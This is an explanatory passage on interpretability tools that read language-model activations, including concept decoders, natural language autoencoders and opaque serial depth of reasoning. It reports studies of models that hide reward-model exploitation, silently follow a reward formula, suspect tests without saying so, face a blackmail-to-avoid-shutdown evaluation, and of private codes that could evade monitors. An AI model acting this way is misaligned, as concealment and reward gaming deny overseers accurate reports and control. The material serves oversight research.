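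### Answering questions from a list of concepts

The Predictive Concept Decoder, which Huang and colleagues developed at the research organisation Transluce, learns its dictionary by predicting text instead of reconstructing activations. For each activation, the encoder computes

h′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁h + b),

where TopK keeps only the 16 largest concept strengths. The decoder is a copy of the language model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the vectors h′ as if they were tokens, followed by ordinary text.

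Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and divide each passage into a beginning, a middle and an end, each 16 tokens long. The language model reads the beginning and the middle, and the encoder turns its activations over the middle into concepts. The decoder then predicts each token of the end from those concepts and the end's earlier tokens. The encoder and decoder train together on up to 144 million tokens. The decoder is a strong language model, and such decoders tend to ignore a latent code, but this objective has no penalty for sending information, so ignoring the concepts brings no advantage.

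In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. The encoder is frozen, so its concepts stay the same. It never receives the question, so it has to send concepts that are useful for many questions. If it did receive a question about marriage, it could use any concept to mean "yes".

The two halves can still come to share a meaning for a concept that its label does not convey. In one example, a system message indicated that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were labeled as being about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder can learn to treat these concepts as signs of a male user, but a person reading the labels has to guess the connection. The decoder also receives each concept's strength, which can leak information just as the scores in a concept bottleneck model can. The list for a whole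 passage is also long, with 16 concepts at each of 16 positions, or 256 entries.

To measure how readable the concepts are, Huang and colleagues sampled 400 of them at random. A language model described each concept from the texts that activated it most. A second model then used the description to predict how strongly the concept would be active in new texts. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the actual strengths. A high score means that people can tell when a concept will be active, but it doesn't show how the decoder interprets the concept.

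The scores rose with more training but began to level off at around 100 million tokens. The concepts were more readable than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text when training used fewer than 36 million tokens, but with more tokens, sparse autoencoders that kept 50 concepts did better. Nearly a third of the dictionary fell out of use during a run of 72 million tokens. Adding a training term that nudges unused concepts towards current activations kept over 90% of the dictionary active.

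The bottleneck did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of answers about users. Huang and colleagues compared the decoder with LatentQA, which receives the activations directly, on held-out questions about gender and age. From 36 million tokens of training onwards, the two were about equally accurate. A decoder trained on the concepts of a frozen sparse autoencoder performed poorly, so the joint training seems to have mattered.

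### Jailbreaks, hints and implanted concepts

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the decoder could report things that the model's own answers left out. They applied three kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse) to 50 harmful actions and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt disguised the request as a lesson in a dream, the decoder named the harmful action 50% of the time, while LatentQA and direct questions to the model all scored below 30%. When the prompt split the request into separate words for a storytelling game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

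In another test, the model had to give a prime number between the 9,950th and the 9,999th, and the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The readers revealed the hint far more often than the model did. The decoder did best without its bottleneck, and with a bottleneck of 16 concepts it began to succeed only after 72 million tokens of training.

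In both tests, the harmful request or the hint was already in the prompt, so anyone who could read the prompt would have found it without the decoder. The tests show that the concepts retain this information and that the decoder reports it more readily than the model does. They are weaker evidence that the decoder revealed how the model arrived at its answer.

A test with implanted concepts avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues gave the model only the message "Hi." and added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to its activations. The text contained no clue, so a correct answer had to come from the activations. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than LatentQA or the model itself. With enough training, it did as well with a bottleneck of 16 concepts as with no bottleneck. However, when Huang and colleagues looked up the dictionary entries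 that best matched each vector, the sparse autoencoder's were relevant more often than the decoder's.

A person can also use the concepts to check a surprising answer. The answer about legal liability from the first section came up for about half of the model's refusals, and in 48 of 50 cases one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. But the same label also covers full stops, responsibility and future events, so the concept could be active for many reasons. The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what the model was considering, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error, so an experiment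 on the model itself supports the decoder's answer.

### From an activation to text and back

Any fixed dictionary limits a reader to the concepts it contains. Instead of using a dictionary, Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* trains language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in free text, but these models have no readable code between the activation and the answer. A natural language autoencoder uses text as its code.

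Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with copies of the model under study. One copy becomes the verbaliser. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation h takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from, becomes the reconstructor. It reads z and produces its own activation at the last token, and a learned linear layer turns this into the reconstruction R(z). Training minimises the average squared error

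L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and of 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

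This loss does not require z to be readable. The verbaliser has also never received an activation in place of a token, so without preparation it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This training usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude receives only the passage, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains, and any biases in them carry over into the verbaliser's descriptions.

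The researchers then train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, because words are discrete choices and the reconstruction error therefore has no gradient with respect to the verbaliser's weights. For their openly available versions, they have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each activation and compare the errors. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce its error on those descriptions.

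Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also keep the text fluent by adding a KL penalty when the verbaliser drifts from its state after the supervised start. This differs from the KL penalty in a variational autoencoder, which discourages the encoder from sending information. A fluent description can carry as much information about the activation as the length limit allows. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

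Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount, and it ended between 0.6 and 0.8. The description doesn't convey the remaining 20% to 40% of the variance, which the model can still use, like the error e in a sparse autoencoder. A good FVE also doesn't guarantee that the description is true, since *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an FVE of 0.70 for a system whose claims were mostly implausible.

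### A model that expected to answer in Russian

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one case the model replied in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

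This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

### Editing the description

The text from a natural language autoencoder goes only to the reconstructor, so changing it has no effect on the model unless somebody puts the result back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description z into a new version z′ about a mouse, and computed

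Δ = R(z′) − R(z).

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at that position. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

Adding the difference preserves everything in the activation that the description missed. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6's behaviour did not change. The same replacement did change the behaviour of Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan for the rhyme. Opus 4.6 may store its plan mainly at another layer or spread it over several positions, in which case activations that the researchers did not replace could still have produced the original rhyme.

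An edit that contains the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment reduces this concern. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit did not name an answer, so the descriptions had apparently captured something the model used to choose one. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

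### Suspicion that a model does not write down

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them, because it may behave differently when it believes the situation is real. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also suspect one without writing it. To look for unwritten suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description for each position. They counted a response as showing test awareness if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test.

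The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate in real conversations on Claude.ai was below 1%.

These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9% of responses would count as aware. The low rate in real conversations suggests that mistakes were rarer than that, but they may be more common in descriptions of text that resembles an exam.

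Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the rate changed as expected. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, which lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But the verbaliser might have been responding to the style of the new prompts. As a more direct check, they added a vector representing being tested to the model's activations. This raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. So the descriptions do seem to respond to a representation of testing inside the model. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

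### An audit with and without the tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared their method with sparse autoencoders in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about these flaws from documents about a fictional Oxford study. The auditor, another language model, had to discover the cause of the target's strange behavior, such as putting chocolate in recipes.

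Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without one found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. It had learned its features from general text, where that idea was rare.

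The natural language autoencoder trained on the same general text, but it had the further advantage that its verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. A description that mentions the Oxford study might therefore come from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. An auditor who only wants a lead may not care which, but the description supports a claim that the target was representing the study at that moment only if it came from the activation. The tool did not significantly increase the number of strange habits that auditors found. It raised the success rate of auditors who could search all of the target's training data, but did not help those who could search only the pretraining documents, where a simple search quickly found the invented study.

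In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on one model could be used on lightly retrained versions of that model without further training. Quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model. They also tested models that had been trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. In most cases, they recovered the word by using the autoencoder to describe how the retrained model's activations differed from the original's.

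### What the text leaves out, and what it costs

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, which starts with supervised training, then uses reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. His paper *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a version for the language model Qwen3-8B with 128-token descriptions, and measures how much they omit. It compares them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations to answer one question each. A probe correctly identified whether a text was positive or negative 88.5% of the time, while a language model that read the descriptions was right 72.5% of the time. When the text was an unfinished multiplication with a two-digit answer, a probe could always identify the answer's first digit from the activation, but only 52% of the descriptions contained it. A fact's absence from a description is therefore weak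 evidence that the model lacks it. Probes work better when researchers know in advance what to look for, but descriptions can suggest possibilities that nobody had thought to test.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes versions trained with a penalty on length, which would reduce that total. A sparse autoencoder or a probe needs only a few simple operations per activation, so unlike a natural language autoencoder, it could monitor a model continuously.

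Because of the compute required, users have to choose which positions to read, and they can miss what matters. One of the 16 evaluations tests whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In this evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, since the suspicion took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long and 50 random positions could easily miss it. But the descriptions of positions right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either.

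## Does text that reconstructs an activation describe it?

In the blackmail test, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions left out a suspicion that the model had written down. Descriptions can also contain false statements. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor can recover the activation from its text, so a good score does not show that the statements in the text are true.

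Text can reconstruct an activation h without describing it accurately, because the loss ‖h − R(z)‖² depends on the description z only through the reconstruction R(z). If a true description and a false one lead to the same reconstruction, they get the same loss.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description that lists apologetic words the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. The list identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The claim gives the activation a purpose. Replacing that purpose with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. An experiment that alters the activation in the model could distinguish the two accounts, because they predict different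 effects.

### Why a false detail can improve the score

A confident guess can lower the reconstruction error even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a passage is about one of ten equally common Korean kings, and each king contributes a component of length 1 to the activation, at right angles to the others. The verbaliser names the right king 30% of the time. When it is wrong, the true king is equally likely to be any of the other nine. The reconstructor learns how reliable the name is and does best by adding 0.3 of the named king's component and 0.7/9 ≈ 0.078 of each of the others. The average squared error is then

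1 − (0.3² + 9 × 0.078²) ≈ 0.86.

If the description mentions only "a Korean king", the reconstructor does best by adding 0.1 of each component, which leaves an error of 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.90. Training therefore favours the name, although it is wrong 70% of the time. Writing "possibly King Jungjong" would give the same error as "King Jungjong", since the reconstructor already discounts the name. A human reader doesn't know how much to discount the name.

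### Hidden photographs and useful reporters

The false name in this example still has its ordinary meaning. Two networks can also develop a private code, in which the reconstructor decodes the text differently from how a person would read it. Dingeto traces hidden messages in reconstruction systems back to CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a version in which one network turned aerial photographs into street maps and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the pair for recovering the original photograph. The recovered photographs contained details that nobody could see in the maps, because the first network had hidden them there as faint, fine-grained patterns, a case of steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.

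Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised a similar worry about language in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They wanted to train a "reporter" that would answer questions about what another AI system knows, including questions whose answers people cannot check. They considered rewarding the reporter when its answers were useful to a further AI system. But the reporter could write whatever a person would expect to read and hide the useful information in its choice of words. A natural language autoencoder resembles this proposal because its text has to be useful to the reconstructor.

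### What rewording can rule out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French, all while keeping the meaning the same. Each change reduced the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact English words or on the order of the points.

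These changes would not remove a code that depends on which claims the text makes. One description of the rhyming couplet mentioned somebody wearing a white jacket, which had nothing to do with the poem. If the reconstructor used this detail to infer something about the model's plan, a French translation would still mention the jacket, and the reconstruction would be almost as accurate.

Removing contradictory claims from the description lowered the FVE substantially, as did cutting it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard the loss as expected, since both rewrites remove information, and do not consider it clear evidence of a code. But the loss from removing contradictions suggests that the reconstructor uses some claims that a careful reader would discard because they contradict the rest.

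In the test by Denamganaï described in the first section, rewording by an outside model typically did little damage to the reconstruction. Shuffling the words did 15.2% as much damage as substituting the description of a different activation. Denamganaï takes this to mean that any convention between verbaliser and reconstructor concerns word order, though shuffling also destroys much of the text's ordinary meaning. About 5% of the rewordings did more than 25% as much damage as a different description, even though a language model judged their meaning unchanged, and reading the text did not reveal which ones these were.

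These results apply only to the systems tested, after the amount of training they received. Reconstruction can improve while the text becomes unreadable, as happened in the garbled runs without a supervised start. Even with a supervised start, the writing got steadily worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a hidden code, although they have not seen this happen.

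### Confabulated details

To find out how often the descriptions are wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The false claims are called confabulations, and most were at least related to the text. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

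The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. This makes it less likely that the reinforcement learning causes confabulation, but the claims did not become more accurate as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. This can happen even when training favours a verbaliser that is usually wrong. In the example of the ten kings, deleting a correct name raises the error from 0.54 to 0.90, and deleting a wrong one lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90. The real results were much noisier, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

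Deleting a false claim that was related to the text lowered the reconstruction score more than deleting an unrelated one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this ordering is expected if the score measures how close a claim's wording is to the activation, and true claims score best only because they tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that the model is planning or believes something. The paper raises a similar objection to the tests of unwritten suspicion in the last section. Making prompts more realistic and steering the model changed how often descriptions mentioned a test, so some state in the model evidently tracks the difference. But that state could represent how artificial the prompt looks instead of a belief that somebody is testing the model.

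Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true, so they recommend reading for recurring themes. However, a mistake the verbaliser makes for a whole kind of text would also recur.

The initial supervised training has a lasting effect on what the descriptions claim. In an experiment described by Denamganaï, Zhang and Turner first trained one verbaliser on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After full training, the two had almost the same reconstruction score (FVE of 0.68 and 0.70), but a language model judged 0.7% of the first verbaliser's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had reduced the second verbaliser's share of plausible claims from 21%. These percentages depend on how strictly the language model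 judged plausibility.

### Picking the activation and picking the claim

A specific enough description should identify the activation it belongs to. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev's descriptions, which did worse than linear probes in the last section, identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But choosing one item from 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, and a description could provide that by getting the topic and type of text right. Chalnev did not take the result as evidence that the descriptions were good.

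Denamganaï tested this distinction directly on a released autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using activations from conversations with real users. For each activation, Denamganaï gave the reconstructor the original description and several alternatives, and recorded how often the original produced the closer reconstruction. One set of alternatives came from other conversations. For another, an outside language model altered a single claim, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright", and a judge confirmed that the meaning had changed. In a third, one word was replaced with a word from another description, whether or not this made a claim false. The table also shows how many degrees each kind of change added to the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation.

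| Alternative | Original was closer | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Description from another conversation | 100% | 23.86° |
| One claim made false | 60.2% | 0.06° |
| One word replaced from another description | 48–51% | 0.05° |
| Light rewording, same meaning | – | 1.78° |

The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. Against a version with one claim made false, it won only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. That result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the small advantage might be due to chance. On average, rewording a true description added far more reconstruction error than making one of its claims false.

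A false claim adds little to the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction in a direction almost at right angles to the error already there. The reconstructions were about 22 degrees from the true activations before any edit, and a one-word edit turned the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees. The new error is therefore roughly √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees, an increase of only 0.06 degrees.

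A person who reads the original description would choose "trademark" over "copyright" because that is the word it uses. The experiment shows that the reconstruction score provides hardly any evidence that the word is correct. The experiment assumes that the original descriptions are true, though some may not be, and it covers only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation. The score might be better or worse evidence for claims about a model's plans, but testing that would require independent knowledge of the plans.

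Dingeto reached a similar result with 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Changing a claim to a false alternative noticeably affected the reconstruction only about 2% of the time. The test misses some claims that the reconstructor uses, so the true share of claims it uses is probably higher. Paraphrasing the text did little damage to the reconstruction, but masking the content words made it much worse, so the reconstruction depended on the gist of the text. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the gist. Many of the details may therefore have been missing from the activations, in which case the verbaliser had to guess them.

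The private codes in Dingeto's toy models had a different cause, because the activations did contain facts that the verbaliser misstated. With the independently trained reconstructor described in the first section, the share of these misstatements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. In one scenario, the code used a statement about something the model had not yet read when Dingeto recorded the activation. The original reconstructor relied on this statement even though it could not have described the activation.

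### Does a description only restate the input?

Even an accurate description of an activation may contain nothing new. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) discuss text inversion, in which an activation reader restates the text around the position it is reading instead of describing what the model has computed. An activation contains a lot of information about recent text, so restating that text can reconstruct the activation well.

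Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some text inversion, with descriptions sometimes quoting the input word for word. The descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the activations came from longer texts, so the descriptions can summarise the input but not reproduce all of it. According to Denamganaï, Anurin (2026) concludes that much of the reconstruction quality of released autoencoders comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt. One model's reconstructor could also use descriptions written for another model, though this was equivalent to losing about 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

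A test that keeps the text the same can separate the two explanations. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three versions of each of four base models. Each version had been further trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever writing it. All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The descriptions of a version's activations included its own secret word at 12% to 25% of prompt positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

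A verbaliser that only restated the prompt could not give three different answers for the same text. The verbalisers were also made for the original models, before the extra training, so their weights did not contain the secrets. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, by contrast, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive. Torrielli and colleagues' experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that a description can convey something from the activation that is absent from the input. But the secret each model had learned was a single word, which is probably easier to detect than a chain of reasoning.

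Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that is implicit in a text but that the model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. The model saw either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the text. It answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. But descriptions that only restated a few passages would probably not have helped Qwen3-8B more than the full text did.

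### Unwritten reasoning and longer training

Auditors most want to know why a model gave an answer. Hu and Greenblatt (2026) test whether descriptions reveal a model's reasoning when it answers mathematics problems without writing any steps. They read only the last position before the answer, but Torrielli and colleagues point out that choosing positions by convention can miss the informative ones.

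Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test. Qwen3-8B had to answer with only a number. A language model then judged whether the description mentioned a plausible technique for the problem, such as Vieta's formula, which relates a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. This is weaker than showing that the model used the technique, because a verbaliser that recognised the type of problem could name the standard method even if the model had reached its answer some other way.

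Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test where the correct answer about the model's behaviour is known. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from a description of the activation at the mark whether the mark had caused the mistake. A summary of the input would help the judge little, because the marked options look the same whether or not the model follows them.

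The researchers tracked these and other scores through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, in 12 runs with several versions of the method. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the scores for mathematical techniques and historical period declined, even though reconstruction continued to improve. The scores for misleading hints and the age of blog authors stayed about the same. Recovery of secret words and of concepts that they had added to the activations kept improving for most of the training.

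Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited space, and that further training fills it with whatever helps reconstruction most. The name of a mathematical technique may matter a great deal to an auditor but barely change the reconstruction. For the hints, the activation may not contain much information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

They also tried rewarding accuracy directly. For the last 50 rounds, a language model judge rewarded claims that the input text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the only clear loss was in detecting added concepts. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Vague statements are rarely false, so they avoid the penalty. The judge can check only claims about the input, so it cannot tell whether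 a description of the model's intentions is correct. If a verbaliser becomes reliable about the text, its other claims may seem more credible than they are.

### Testing a claim on the model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes presenting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does. The second kind would count as hypotheses until tested by experiment. A researcher could edit one of these claims and run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the score does not support the claim. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit and the mouse.

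Steering results can still be open to interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised, and the model shifted to odd numbers when they added the resulting vector. They take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. But the model may have responded to the vector much as it would to an instruction that even numbers lose points. Under both interpretations, something related to the description affects the choice, but that alone doesn't show that the model held the belief.

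### Training the model instead of its reader

Dingeto first tried two obvious remedies. One rewarded the verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction, but this changed how it divided its sentences without increasing the number of such claims. The other trained the examined model to move its activations towards their reconstructions, which was worse because it erased whatever the description had failed to convey.

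The remedy that worked, RECAP, trains the examined model to keep chosen facts easy to read. Dingeto attaches simple linear classifiers, called heads, to one of the model's layers and minimises

language-modelling loss + w × head loss,

where the head loss measures how badly the heads predict the chosen facts from the activation, and w sets its weight. The facts come from the text or from the known structure of the artificial data, so there is no description through which a private code could satisfy this objective. Dingeto then measures success with newly trained probes, because the model and its own heads might adapt to each other.

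In the toy models, the probes could read all the chosen facts, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New autoencoders trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

The results were less complete for Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to make it easy to tell from an activation which of them had occurred recently. New probes distinguished present from absent words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a control model. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, an increase not distinguishable from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. When a new verbaliser stated that one of the words had occurred, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the control.

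The probes can also expose false descriptions. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with the false word that worsened the reconstruction score least. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the penalty for a false word. The probes, which read the activation directly, still separated the false words from the true ones with an AUC of 0.95. Probes on the control model did no better than chance.

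This protection covers only facts someone chose in advance. Dingeto's probes had no advantage on other words, so the method would not help with a hidden motive that nobody thought to include. It also requires access to the model's training, and the facts became hard to read again within a few hundred steps of further training without the heads. Above all, RECAP makes a model store a fact legibly without making the model use it. In Dingeto's test, changing the stored content hardly altered the model's behaviour. A model could store a fact legibly at one layer and base its decision on another copy elsewhere.

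### Content that resists description

An activation may contain information that is hard for a verbaliser to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which makes it behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. The model may be unable to state the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model might have the same limitation.

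Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M is a mild example. When the probes identified as many of the chosen words as the verbaliser did, about 80% of their answers were right, compared with 44% to 63% of the verbaliser's. A larger reconstructor, a direct reward for true statements and several other changes did not close the gap. The activations therefore contained information that a simple classifier could read but the verbaliser did not reliably express. Pythia-160M is a small model, so a larger verbaliser might do better.

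Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such content does not appear to have hindered their audits so far. Successful audits are limited evidence of this, because auditors who rely on descriptions are unlikely to notice what the descriptions cannot express.

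## Does written reasoning limit what a model can compute unseen?

Unlike the descriptions in the last two sections, a chain of thought is part of the model's own computation, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, which sends vectors up through its layers. At each layer, a position can use results from the layer below, at its own position and earlier ones. Only the token the model writes can carry a result from a high layer back to a low one. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model therefore has to write something down before it can continue in the next pass.

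### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model as a circuit of simple gates, most of which combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Steps that can happen at the same time count once, so adding four numbers has a depth of 2 and adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

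Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2, for a multiplication and an activation function. The second has a depth of 4, because it also adds four products. The output layer has a depth of 3, for a multiplication and the same addition, so the total depth is 9.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through anything readable. If every written token counts as readable, this is the depth of a single forward pass, however long the reasoning is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on this depth of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger figure.

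Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

A 32-layer model that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and reads a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can perform up to 2.6 million steps in a row, but it has to write a token at least every 2,624 steps. Among openly available models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years.

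The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over repeated passes, carrying both vectors and tokens from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if these intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

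Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule to settle such cases. Outputs count as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, if nobody has since added new kinds of output, and if nobody has modified the model to treat them as a different kind of data. The last condition excludes a model that uses a natural language autoencoder to turn its activations into text and passes that text from step to step. If the activations can be reconstructed almost perfectly from the text, passing on the text is little different from passing on the activations themselves.

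Under this rule, a developer can work out the depth before training starts, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not change it, even if the reasoning becomes garbled. A low depth means that long calculations have to pass through tokens, but it does not guarantee that people will understand those tokens.

### What remains available beside the text

The written reasoning limits the number of successive steps but not what information reaches the answer. The model still has access to the question while it writes, and its attention heads can read stored activations from every earlier position.

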